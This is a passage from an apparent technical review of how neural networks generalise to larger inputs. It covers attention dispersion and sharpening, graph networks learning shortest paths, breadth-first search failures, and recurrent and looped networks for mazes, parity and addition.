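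The blurring is the dilution that Singh and colleagues described in their copying task, and it follows from softmax, the formula for attention weights. If the right item scores m points more than each of the other n − 1 items, its share of the attention is 1/(1 + (n − 1)·exp(−m)). With a margin of 5, it gets 91 per cent of the attention among 16 items, 54 per cent among 128, 13 per cent among 1,024 and less than 1 per cent among 16,384. To keep half the attention, the item would need a margin that grows with the logarithm of n.

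In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that this spreading, which they call dispersion, is inevitable in ordinary transformers. With a finite vocabulary and fixed parameters, the scores in each layer must stay within some range δ. With n items, none can then receive more than exp(δ)/n of the attention, so every item's share tends to zero as n grows.

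The proof does not establish how soon this becomes a problem, which depends heavily on δ. The group measured an average range of 5.7 across the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model, on about 4,000 tokens of code. A head with that range can give one token at most 7 per cent of its attention at that length. The widest range was 14.8, which would let a head give half its attention to one token among 2.6 million. The result is compatible with the near-perfect sorting of two-stage networks, because a list of different whole numbers from 1 to 256 cannot grow without limit.

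Veličković and colleagues also trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent at 16 items to 89.7 per cent at 128, 53.8 per cent at 1,024 and 12.4 per cent at 16,384. After training, they tried to sharpen the attention by dividing the scores by a temperature, a number below 1 that depended on how spread out the attention was. This raised accuracy at 1,024 items to only 57.7 per cent.

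Veličković and colleagues argue that giving all the attention to the highest-scoring item would reduce accuracy, because a wrong item is more likely to have the highest score in a large set. Their milder sharpening leaves some weight on the other items, and it could direct more attention to the right item even when that item did not score highest.

A network can still answer correctly when its attention is spread out. *Learning What's Missing* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies the task of identifying which symbols are missing from an input. The paper proves that if a simple one-layer network separates missing symbols from present ones by a margin C on inputs of one and two symbols, and meets a further balance condition, it remains correct at every length. But the guaranteed margin falls to 2C/s for s symbols, which is a tenth of C at length 20. In the paper's experiments, dropout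 (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and averaging the network's parameters over time each improved results on longer inputs.

### Sharpening attention as inputs grow

Since the required margin grows with the logarithm of n, one remedy is to multiply the scores by s·log n, where the network learns s. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, shows that the right item's share then approaches 1 as n grows if its margin is greater than 1/s. With s = 0.43 and the same margin of 5, the right item gets 96 per cent of the attention among 16 items and more than 99.9 per cent among 1,024. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, also arrive at a factor of order log n in a simplified model. With a smaller factor, the vectors of all the tokens collapse towards one direction, and with a larger one,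 tokens stop exchanging information.

The right amount of sharpening depends on how close the competing scores are to the highest. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, count how many items score within each distance of the highest. If all the competitors are the same distance Δ below it, the scores need a multiplier of about (log n)/Δ, so halving the distance doubles the sharpening required. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, consider random vectors that crowd closer to the target as their number grows. The multiplier must then grow as a power of n, much faster than log n. The numbers in a sorting task can also crowd together as the list grows, at least until neighbours differ by only 1, and this can make attention spread out more.

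Sharp attention can also focus on the wrong item. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained one-layer networks with log n scaling to return the symbol at a requested position. At ten times the training length, accuracy was about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Small errors in the parameters moved the attention peak away from the requested position, and some of these errors grew with the square of the position. Zhu and Chiang calculated that the share of parameter settings that solve the task exactly shrinks as 1/n³. A redesign that removed the fastest-growing error improved this to 1/n and raised accuracy to 85 per cent.

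Another approach replaces softmax with a function that can give items exactly zero weight. In one such function, an item's weight is the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, or zero if it doesn't, and the threshold is chosen so that the weights add up to 1. Scores of 3, 2.5 and 1 give a threshold of 2.25 and weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Adding any number of items with scores below 2.25 would not change these weights.

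Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, tested a related function called entmax, and a version, ASEntmax, that also learns how to scale the scores with length. They trained two-layer networks to sort 64 items and measured the percentage of longer lists sorted entirely correctly:

| Attention method | 128 items | 256 items | 512 items |
|---|---|---|---|
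| Softmax | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax with log n scaling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax over the 32 highest scores | 92.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Entmax | 99.3 | 57.8 | 0 |
| ASEntmax | 100 | 79.7 | 0 |

Sparse attention clearly helped, but every method failed at eight times the training length. The softmax result is much worse than that of Gatmiry and colleagues' two-stage networks, but the two are not directly comparable. Vasylenko and colleagues used position information in half of the attention heads and required the whole list to be right, while Gatmiry and colleagues used no position encoding and scored each number separately on longer lists.

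The best method also depends on the task. When the networks had to look up stored values at 1,024 times the training length, ASEntmax scored 95.3 per cent, log n scaling 26.7 and softmax 3.0. For copying at 64 times the training length, log n scaling did best, with 95.8 per cent against 86.6 for ASEntmax. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that softmax restricted to a fixed number of the highest scores does not disperse. Yet in the lookup task, the version restricted to 32 scores fell to 6.2 per cent at only four times the training length, while ordinary softmax still scored 100.

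## Shortest paths on larger graphs

The task is to find the length of the shortest route from one node of a graph, the source, to every other node, given the length of each edge. Like sorting, this involves repeatedly picking the smallest number. The sorting networks had to learn how to find the next number in a list, but here designers can build the minimum into the network. Larger graphs can have longer routes, larger distances and more neighbours per node.

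The Bellman-Ford algorithm solves the task by repeating one update. It starts with a distance of 0 at the source and infinity everywhere else. At each step, the new distance of node v is the smallest of its old distance and the sums dᵤ + wᵤᵥ, where dᵤ is the old distance of a neighbour u and wᵤᵥ is the length of the edge between u and v. Suppose a graph has a source S, three other nodes A, B and C, and edges S–A of length 4, S–B of length 1, A–B of length 2, A–C of length 1 and B–C of length 5.

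| After step | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In the second step, A's distance falls from 4 to 3, because the route through B has length 1 + 2 = 3. C's distance becomes 4 + 1 = 5, because this step still uses A's old distance. The third step corrects it to 3 + 1 = 4. After k steps, each distance is the length of the shortest route with at most k edges. The update is the same in every graph, but a larger graph may need more steps.

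A graph neural network can perform this update if each node takes the minimum of its neighbours' messages instead of their sum. Each layer computes hᵥ = g(minᵤ f(hᵤ, wᵤᵥ), hᵥ), where f and g are small networks and each node v is its own neighbour, with wᵥᵥ = 0. If f adds its two inputs and g returns the minimum, the layer performs exactly one Bellman-Ford step.

### Building in the minimum

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, call this kind of match algorithmic alignment. A network aligns well with an algorithm if it can simulate the algorithm by having each of its component networks learn a simple function. They measure alignment by multiplying the number of components by the number of examples that the hardest component needs. A graph neural network only has to learn the Bellman-Ford update, whereas a plain feedforward network, which passes its whole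 input through a fixed series of layers, has to learn the entire loop over nodes and steps.

The group tested this on a variant of the shortest-path problem in which the networks also had to learn the costs. Graph neural networks with four rounds of message passing reached 94 per cent accuracy, almost the same as with seven, while networks with fewer rounds or no message passing did not generalise well. Input format also affected accuracy. A feedforward network trained to find the difference between the highest and lowest values in a set scored 9 per cent on unsorted values and 100 per cent on sorted ones, where it only had to subtract the first value from the last. But the theory concerns how many examples a network needs to do well on similar inputs, and does not cover larger graphs.

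In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied feedforward networks built from ReLU units, which output a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Outside the training range, the output of such a network approaches a straight line in every direction from the origin. The proof assumes an extremely wide two-layer network, but in experiments ordinary networks also became almost perfectly linear soon after leaving the training range. They therefore failed to extrapolate squares, square roots and cosines. They could extrapolate a linear function if the training examples covered every direction, but often failed if one input was always positive or constant in training.

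In the Bellman-Ford update, the sum dᵤ + wᵤᵥ is linear but the minimum is not. A network that adds up the messages from each node's neighbours has to approximate the minimum with its ReLU components, which can become inaccurate when distances are larger than in training. A network with a built-in minimum only has to learn the linear part. Xu and colleagues found that the built-in minimum greatly reduced errors on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and edge lengths, but helped less on familiar graphs. They proved a version of this claim for the simpler task of finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has.

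Errors still depended on the training graphs. For shortest paths, errors were higher when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense. For finding the largest number of neighbours any node has, errors were higher when the training graphs were cycles or other graphs whose nodes have nearly equal numbers of neighbours.

A designer can also put the non-linear step into the input. To predict how bodies move under gravity, the group supplied the gravitational term for each pair of bodies, so the network only had to add the terms. Like shared position labels for addition, this requires the designer to already know the rule.

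### Small training graphs with a guarantee

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network with a built-in minimum operation can learn Bellman-Ford from a few small graphs and apply it to graphs of any size. The simplest example in the paper has one layer and five parameters. Where its ReLU units are active, it computes the minimum of a·dᵤ + c·wᵤᵥ + e over the neighbours u, so a correct update requires a = c = 1 and e = 0. Eight training graphs, each a path with one or two edges, are enough to determine these values. If the error at every node of these graphs is below ε/20, the error on any graph is at most ε times the correct distance, plus ε.

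A larger network has spare parameters, which could change its answers on unfamiliar graphs without affecting the training error. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a sparsity penalty, a fixed amount η for every non-zero parameter. A network with L layers, whose components have m layers each, needs only mL + mK + K non-zero parameters to perform K steps. If K, L and m are all 2, the total is ten. They chose training graphs that no network can solve with fewer non-zero parameters. Most are paths with K + 1 edges, at most two of which have non-zero length.

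Bellman-Ford therefore achieves the lowest possible value of the training error plus the penalty. If a network comes within ε of that minimum, every K-step distance it computes, on any graph, is correct to within a factor of 1 ± Mε, where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training set. Since ε must be smaller than η, the guarantee does not cover a network with even one superfluous parameter. A low enough penalised error on small graphs can identify a network that generalises, whereas perfect accuracy on short sums could not identify which addition networks did.

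The proof does not show that training will reach such a low value. Gradient-based training cannot directly minimise a count of non-zero parameters, so the group penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which also pushes many parameters towards zero. They trained a two-layer network on two Bellman-Ford steps and tested it on 200 graphs, including cycles, dense random graphs and complete graphs of up to 200 nodes. The relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

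A second test used sparse random graphs in which nodes had five neighbours on average. The group applied the two-step network three times to compute six steps.

| Steps and training | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Two steps, penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Six steps, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| Six steps, penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

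Over two steps, having more nodes did little harm even without the penalty, perhaps because the built-in minimum already suits the task. The penalty mattered more when the network was applied repeatedly. Without it, errors were three to five times as large after six steps as after two. Longer routes need more steps, so this affects how long a route the network can handle on large graphs.

### Covering graphs of every size

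In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) extend the guarantee to other algorithms with a covering argument. They define a distance between inputs that makes similar neighbourhoods close even if the graphs differ in size. They then choose a finite training set such that every possible input lies within a small distance r of some training example. If neither the correct answer nor the network's answer can change by more than B times the distance between two inputs, the network's error on a new input is at most its error on the nearby training example plus 2Br. With B = 2, r = 0.01 and a training error of 0.01, the error is at most 0.05 on every graph.

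To keep the network's answer from changing too quickly, the group uses the network's parameters to calculate an upper limit on the answer's rate of change, and adds a penalty whenever this limit exceeds the one for the target algorithm.

A finite set can cover graphs of every size only if the network combines messages in a suitable way. If it takes their minimum, a node with 1,000 neighbours can be close to one with ten, as long as every message to one node resembles some message to the other. If it takes their average, the messages must occur in similar proportions. An ordinary sum rules out a finite cover. In a complete graph, where every node is joined to every other, the number of neighbours grows without limit as the graph gets larger. Any distance that limits how much this number can differ between nearby graphs must keep complete graphs of different sizes apart, so no finite set can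 cover them all. The guarantee therefore does not apply to such sums, though networks may still be able to learn them.

The argument also covers PageRank, which scores each node by repeatedly averaging its neighbours' scores. Each step shrinks the remaining error by a fixed factor, so the number of steps needed does not depend on the size of the graph. With a factor of 0.85, 29 steps bring the error below 0.01 on any graph. Bellman-Ford needs more steps for longer routes, so the guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps. The knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, can be rewritten as a shortest-path problem. The guarantee then holds for any weight limit, but only for a bounded number of items.

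In general, the theorem guarantees that a suitable training set exists but gives no practical way to find it. It also assumes that inputs stay within a bounded range, that networks with a bounded rate of change can approximate the algorithm, and that training reaches a low enough error.

For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues specify a training set of K + 1 paths, which is enough to teach K steps. Their penalty is a weighted sum of the parameters' absolute values, which gradient-based training can use directly. If the penalised error is within ε of its minimum, for ε below one half, the error for a distance x is at most ε(x + 1). The training set is smaller than that of Nerem and colleagues, but the network must have exactly K layers, and the edge lengths and the penalty's strength grow exponentially with K. Wittig and colleagues outline ways to avoid this growth.

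In the experiments, networks with two or three layers learned two or three steps. Errors were about the same on graphs of 1,024 nodes as on graphs of 64 nodes, even when the number of neighbours grew with the graph. With the new penalty, the error was 0.0032 at 64 nodes and 0.0033 at 1,024. Penalising an unweighted sum of absolute values gave 0.0061 and 0.0056. Penalising squared values gave 0.0336 and 0.0369, with large differences between runs.

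### Tasks that standard message passing cannot learn

These results depend on the input marking the source. Without a mark, a message-passing network cannot distinguish between the nodes of a cycle whose edges all have the same length, so it must give them all the same answer, although their distances from the source differ. On random graphs of 64 nodes, Wittig and colleagues found an error of about 0.97 without the mark and 0.0035 with it.

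Marking one node is not enough for every task. A minimum spanning tree is the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. Suppose six nodes form two triangles of edges with weight 1, and an edge of weight 10 joins each node of one triangle to its counterpart in the other. The minimum spanning tree needs two edges from each triangle and one edge of weight 10, for a total of 14. If the edges of weight 1 instead form a single ring and those of weight 10 join opposite nodes, five edges of weight 1 are enough, and the total is 5. In both graphs, every node has two edges of weight 1 and one of weight 10, leading to nodes of the same kind. Standard message passing therefore gives the same answer for both, however many layers or training examples it has. Wittig and colleagues prove that a more expressive design can compute the total weight.

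### Neighbourhoods that change with size

A network that can compute the right answer may still learn a different rule if large graphs contain neighbourhoods that were absent from its training data. Yehudai and colleagues describe neighbourhoods by their d-patterns. If the nodes have no features, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbours, and its 2-pattern also records how many neighbours each of those neighbours has. A network with d layers must produce the same output for all nodes with the same d-pattern. A network with a few more layers can produce any chosen output for each d-pattern in a finite set.

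The training data therefore does not determine a network's answers for patterns that occur only in large graphs. So if every large graph contains such a pattern, the failure that Yehudai and colleagues proved possible for counting edges can occur in any task that a graph neural network can solve. In experiments on artificial graphs, the more the patterns in small and large graphs differed, the more trained networks tended towards solutions that fail on large graphs.

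A sparsity penalty does not always help. Yehudai and colleagues show that, for counting edges, the solution that generalises need not be the one with the smallest parameters, whether measured by absolute or squared values. The penalty works for Bellman-Ford because the designers chose training graphs for which the correct algorithm is also the sparsest solution. When nobody knows the algorithm, researchers can also train on unlabelled large graphs. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks to describe the local patterns in both small and large graphs, which raised classification accuracy on large real graphs by 4 per cent on average.

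Matching these patterns is not always enough either. *Tackling Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data* (2023) points out that the d-patterns in a cycle are the same whatever its length, because every node has two neighbours. Small and large graphs can therefore have the same local patterns but differ in a property that matters to the task.

Tasks with a separate answer for each node seem less sensitive to graph size than tasks with one answer for the whole graph. Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025), in *GraphUniverse*, trained networks on artificial graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 700. Accuracy at identifying each node's community fell by only about 2 per cent. It probably helped that the graph generator sets the average number of neighbours separately from the number of nodes, so larger graphs did not necessarily contain unfamiliar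 neighbourhoods.

The second task was to count the triangles in the whole graph. Only three of the nine designs did this well at the training sizes. One of them, GIN, a message-passing network that sums the vectors of each node's neighbours, failed on larger graphs. The other two still worked on larger graphs: GPS, which adds attention across the whole graph, and neural sheaf diffusion, which learns how to transform the messages along each edge. Neural sheaf diffusion ran out of memory on the largest graphs, however. Both designs had lost slightly more accuracy than the others on the community task. Networks can therefore generalise to larger graphs on a graph-level task, but this can require a different design.

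### Intermediate steps that fit until the search gets deep

In the CLRS benchmark, networks learn to imitate 30 classical algorithms by being shown the correct intermediate result of each step, called a hint. One of these algorithms is breadth-first search, which finds shortest paths when all edges have the same length. It first reaches the starting node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. The hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far.

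In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained recurrent graph networks on this task, using small graphs from SALSA-CLRS, a sparse version of the benchmark. These graphs had at most 16 nodes, and in 99 per cent of them every node was within five steps of the source. The tests included chains of 64 tightly connected groups of 16 nodes each, where the search could take more than 100 steps. Of 23 networks with different random seeds, 17 solved these chains perfectly. The other six failed, although they had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. One of the six was exact up to step 15 but had marked every node as reached by step 17, an error the researchers call a premature flood.

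The training data could hardly have prevented it, because in the training graphs the search reached only 156 of the 61,200 nodes after step five. The hints therefore did little to constrain what the networks did after that step. As with short parity strings, more than one rule fitted all the training examples.

In these networks, an input giving each node's number of neighbours triggered the failures. Only one node in the training set had as many as 15 neighbours, while every node in the long chains had at least that many. The unfamiliar input gradually moved the network's hidden state towards the values that mean "reached". When the researchers set this input to the equivalent of about 13 neighbours at every node, one network flooded after 48 steps, and at 24 neighbours it flooded after two. Chains of smaller groups caused no failures, even when more than 80 steps deep, so depth alone was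 not the cause.

Fixing the neighbour-count input at a typical value removed every failure without retraining. Training without that input also worked, as did adding 200 dense graphs to the training set. Clearing the hidden state before every step, in both training and testing, prevented the floods too, because the network then carried forward only the set of reached nodes. But when the researchers removed the neighbour count and had the network sum its neighbours' states instead of averaging them, 15 of 23 networks failed. A sum grows with the number of neighbours, so it can take a network outside its training range even when the neighbour count is not an input.

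Three of the benchmark's own designs do not take a neighbour count as input, yet of the 25 networks with these designs that had learned the small graphs well, four also flooded. They began flooding at nearly the same step on sparse mazes as on dense chains, which suggests a different cause. Most of the benchmark's test graphs are too shallow to reveal this flooding. On the deepest set, whose graphs have 1,600 nodes, one network flooded in 199 of the 200 graphs tested. The study covers only breadth-first search, so it does not show how common such failures are for other algorithms.

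### Approximate answers to hard problems

For some problems, no known algorithm finds the best answer quickly on large graphs, so a network can at most imitate a good approximation. In the minimum vertex cover problem, each node has a weight, and the task is to choose the set of nodes with the smallest total weight that touches every edge. In *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, He and Vitercik (2025) trained networks to imitate a primal-dual algorithm, which builds a solution by assigning the nodes' weights to the edges.

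Suppose nodes A, B and C form a path, with weights of 4, 2 and 4. The algorithm divides each node's remaining weight by its number of uncovered edges, which gives 4, 1 and 4. For each edge, it takes the smaller value at the two ends, which is 1 for both edges, and subtracts it from the weights of both end nodes. B is on both edges, so its weight falls to 0 and it joins the cover, which now covers both edges. In larger graphs, the algorithm repeats these steps until it has covered every edge. For vertex cover, the total weight of the chosen nodes is at most about twice the optimum.

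The network represents the nodes and edges of the original problem as two groups of nodes in a new graph. One message-passing step takes a minimum to find how much each edge contributes, and another adds up the contributions at each original node. A sum is less risky here than in the search task, because the correct total at a node never exceeds the node's remaining cost, however many edges it has.

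He and Vitercik trained the networks on 1,000 graphs of 16 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes. The training data included the algorithm's intermediate steps and optimal solutions, which a conventional solver can find quickly for small graphs. They also tested two related problems, set cover and hitting set. The table gives the cost of the network's solution divided by the cost of the algorithm's, so values below 1 mean the network did better.

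| Task and training | 16 nodes | 128 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover, steps and optimal solutions | 0.943 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| Vertex cover, steps only | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Vertex cover, optimal solutions only | 1.142 | 1.099 | 1.095 |
| Set cover, steps and optimal solutions | 0.979 | 0.915 | 0.913 |
| Hitting set, steps and optimal solutions | 0.989 | 0.965 | 1.027 |

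When trained only on the algorithm's steps, the network roughly matched the algorithm at every size. When also trained on optimal solutions, it outperformed the algorithm, and for vertex cover and set cover it kept this advantage up to 64 times the training size. For hitting set, it was slightly ahead at 512 nodes but fell behind at 1,024. The hitting set version takes a minimum over the whole graph at every step, so an error in one place can affect all the others, which may explain the decline.

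The built-in minimum also mattered here. When He and Vitercik replaced it with an average, the vertex-cover ratio rose from 1.031 at 16 nodes to 1.126 at 1,024. These ratios compare the network with the approximation algorithm, not the best possible solution, so they do not measure how close the answers on large graphs are to optimal.

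## Mazes and sums solved by repeating one layer

Larger problems often need more steps of computation, just as longer routes through a graph need more Bellman-Ford steps. One structural prior for such tasks is to train a single block of layers and apply it repeatedly, with more repetitions for larger problems. Nerem and colleagues did this when they ran a two-step network three times to compute six steps. A network that reuses one block can run for longer with the parameters it already has, whereas an ordinary network has separate parameters for each layer, so any layers added after training would need training too. The repeated block processes the whole input at every step, so the number of steps need not match the input length, as it does in recurrent networks that track parity one symbol at a time.

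Dead-end filling, a simple rule for mazes, shows why the number of repetitions has to grow. It blocks every open cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the exit. Suppose a corridor runs from the start S through cells a, b and c to the exit E, and a side passage of three cells, d, e and f, branches off at b.

| Round | Cell filled | Cells still open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | S, a, b, c, E, d, e, f |
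| 1 | f | S, a, b, c, E, d, e |
| 2 | e | S, a, b, c, E, d |
| 3 | d | S, a, b, c, E |
| 4 | None | S, a, b, c, E |

After three rounds, only the route remains open, and further rounds change nothing. The filling advances one cell per round, so a side passage of 30 cells takes 30 rounds. A network that always performs three rounds would solve the small maze but leave most of the longer passage open. The same rule works in any maze without loops, whatever its size.

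### From 9 × 9 mazes to 13 × 13

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on images of 50,000 mazes measuring 9 × 9 and tested them on mazes measuring 13 × 13. The networks repeated a block of four convolutional layers, in which each pixel's new value depends only on nearby pixels. An answer counted as correct only if it marked the shortest path exactly. Networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes when tested with 20 repetitions and more than 70 per cent when tested with 25.

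The group also trained networks to write the running parity of 32-bit strings. On 40-bit strings, networks trained with 9 to 11 repetitions got 25 to 35 per cent right when tested with the same number, and more than 90 per cent right when tested with additional repetitions. The answer was taken from the repetition with the highest confidence. Ordinary networks as deep as 16 repetitions did far worse, although each of their outputs could draw on just as much of the input. The gain therefore did not come merely from outputs drawing on more of the input.

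### Losing the answer by running too long

The test problems were only slightly larger than the training problems, and the networks failed if they ran for much longer. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. A network may solve a 13 × 13 maze and then lose the solution as the layer keeps repeating.

In the original design, each state depends only on the one before, φₙ = r(φₙ₋₁), where r is the repeated block. The network receives the maze only at the start, so it cannot recover any detail that later repetitions distort. The group's first remedy, recall, supplies the input x again at every step: φₙ = r(φₙ₋₁, x).

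The second remedy changes the training. The group runs the network for a random number of repetitions, then trains it to reach the solution from the resulting state within a further random number. The two runs together never exceed 30 repetitions. This trains the network to improve imperfect states, and it cannot rely on behaviour that suits only one particular repetition, such as the fifth.

With both remedies, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97 per cent of 59 × 59 mazes. Networks with recall alone solved 83 per cent, and those without recall failed. On running parity, networks with both remedies trained on 32-bit strings solved more than 97 per cent of 512-bit strings after about 200 repetitions, while the original design solved none. Networks with recall alone reached the same accuracy but took about twice as many repetitions.

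Bansal and colleagues then tested the networks on 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201, using 2,000 repetitions. The networks solved 74 and got just one pixel out of 166,464 wrong in each of another 20.

Networks with recall settle into a stable state. When the group erased the state of a network that had already solved its maze, the network solved the maze again. It also returned to the solution of the maze in its input after they replaced its state with one from a different maze. A network without recall could not do this, because if it reached the same final state from every starting point, it would give every maze the same answer.

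The choice of training objective can undo these gains. In a preliminary experiment, the group penalised errors more heavily at later repetitions. The resulting networks solved 93.8 per cent of 33 × 33 mazes, which are more than three times as wide as the training mazes, but no 59 × 59 mazes.

More recent networks have solved every test maze on this benchmark. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of cells that all follow one learned rule. Each cell sees only the 3 × 3 square around it, and a random selection of cells updates at every step. The network explores many paths at once, and then waves travel back along the dead ends and erase them, much as in dead-end filling.

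| Maze size | Bansal and colleagues, 784,000 parameters | Etcheverry and colleagues, 10,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 99.9% (100 steps) | 100% (300 steps) |
| 59 × 59 | 97.3% (1,000 steps) | 100% (2,000 steps) |
| 201 × 201 | 74.0% (2,000 steps) | 100% (13,000 steps) |

The smaller network takes more steps because information moves only one cell at a time, but at the largest size it needs about one forty-fourth of the computation. Its training resembles the second remedy of Bansal and colleagues. Some examples start from stored states that the network has partly developed, and the researchers damage or add noise to some of these states. They found that generalisation depended on both measures.

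### Supplying the number of steps

A transformer can also repeat a block, which makes it a looped transformer. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* gives the network the number of steps that each training example needs, but not the results of those steps. For binary addition, a suitable step adds each column without carrying and writes the carries, shifted one column to the left, as the second number. For example, 011 + 001 becomes 010 + 010, then 000 + 100, then 100 + 000. A carry can cross all n columns, so n + 1 steps are always enough. For copying, each step can shift the string by one place, and for parity, each step can add one more bit to the running result.

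During training, the network must produce the right answer after a given number of steps, such as 10 for a 10-bit parity problem and 11 for an 11-bit one, so the same block has to work for many different step counts. The network is therefore more likely to learn a step that works at every length, and nobody has to write out the intermediate results. However, the designer must know how the number of steps grows with the input.

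The networks had no position encodings and were trained on lengths below 20. They remained almost perfect at parity on inputs longer than 40 bits, and at addition and copying on inputs about ten symbols longer than the training limit, where ordinary transformers failed. Supplying the input again at every step generally helped, as it had with mazes, and so did using a variable number of steps rather than a fixed one.

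The effect of a wrong step count depends on the task. On addition, copying, multiplication and listing the distinct symbols in a string, the trained networks kept their answers for some time after reaching them, although they were not trained to, so a few extra steps did little harm. On parity and on counting the 1s in a string, the answers kept changing, so the network had to stop at the right step.

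These networks apparently do not follow the hand-written loops exactly. If run for too long, the hand-written copying loop would shift the string past its proper place, whereas the parity loop would run out of bits to add and its answer would stay the same. In the trained networks, extra steps left the output unchanged on copying but not on parity.

If the number of steps needed is unknown, the network can stop at the step where it is most confident. This worked well when the researchers chose one step count for a whole test set of equal-length inputs. Choosing separately for each input worked almost as well on tasks where the answers stopped changing, but less well on parity and counting.

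### Learning when to stop

Even with the right number of loops, training may not find a step that generalises. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* repeated the addition experiment with 32 random seeds and three other tasks with 18. Networks that did equally well on short inputs differed widely on long ones, and fixing either the initial parameters or the order of the data did not remove the variation. When the loop count equalled the input length, average accuracy on addition had fallen below 90 per cent by 25 digits, worse than the earlier work reported from five runs. It is unclear why the results differ.

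The researchers suspected that tying the loop count to the input length made the networks depend on that exact count, so they tried adding a random number from −5 to 5 to the count during training. They also tried letting the network learn when to stop. After each loop t, a small component computes the probability rₜ that the network stops there if it has not already stopped. The overall chance of stopping at loop t is therefore rₜ multiplied by (1 − rᵢ) for every earlier loop i. Training samples one stopping point per example and makes it more likely to be chosen again if the error there was lower than usual. In testing, the network uses the most probable count, up to a limit of 30.

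The table shows the average percentage of correct answers at lengths from 20 to 60, after training on lengths below 20. The first number uses each method's own stopping rule. The number in brackets uses the best loop count for each input, which requires knowing the correct answer.

| Task | Always 20 loops | One loop per symbol (n) | n ± 5 in training | Learned stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 17.8 (34.2) | 14.3 (22.1) | 29.6 (30.9) | 39.2 (45.0) |
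| Bracket matching | 51.8 (84.6) | 34.2 (66.6) | 85.4 (88.2) | 93.2 (97.5) |
| Unique set | 24.4 (66.1) | 64.5 (78.5) | 68.8 (73.2) | 77.5 (82.8) |
| Copying | 33.0 (62.3) | 43.8 (68.7) | 54.4 (55.9) | 41.3 (43.2) |

With fixed loop counts, the networks often reached the right answer at some point but did not stop there. Random counts nearly eliminated this problem. Learned stopping did best on three of the four tasks and also made results more consistent between runs. On addition, the standard deviation between runs was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.9 with one loop per digit. Addition remained far from solved, and coupled position labels let networks add much longer numbers.

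On the copying task, learned stopping reduced the variation between runs but also lowered accuracy, so the results were consistently poor. The limit of 30 loops cannot explain this, because accuracy was hardly better at the best loop count, which could be as high as n + 2.

In other experiments on addition, training on the average error over all the nearby loop counts, instead of sampling one, reduced the variation further but lowered accuracy from 29.6 to 26.2 per cent. The stability therefore comes from training at several counts, which does not require random sampling. PonderNet, an older method, weights the error at each count by its stopping probability. It often settled on almost a single count, and its accuracy at the best count was 29.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15.1.

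Learned stopping could collapse in the same way. The researchers prevented this with a small reward for keeping several counts likely. Accuracy at the best count was 45.0 per cent with this reward, 12.5 per cent without it, and 31.4 per cent with a reward 100 times as large.

More loops in training did not always help either. Raising the maximum number of loops from 5 to 10 increased accuracy from 26.3 to 48.7 per cent, but a maximum of 20 gave 45.0 per cent. Random sums may need few loops, because the column-by-column method above takes about as many steps as the longest chain of carries, which averages only about six columns in random 60-digit binary sums.

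### Sudokus of other sizes

Several recent models apply repetition to harder puzzles. The best known are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). *Less is More* (2025) introduced TRM as a simpler alternative to HRM that improves its answer by repeating one small network. Most tests of these models do not measure size generalisation. For example, *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of steps in one task and the range of values in another, but keeps every Sudoku at 9 × 9 and every maze at 30 × 30.

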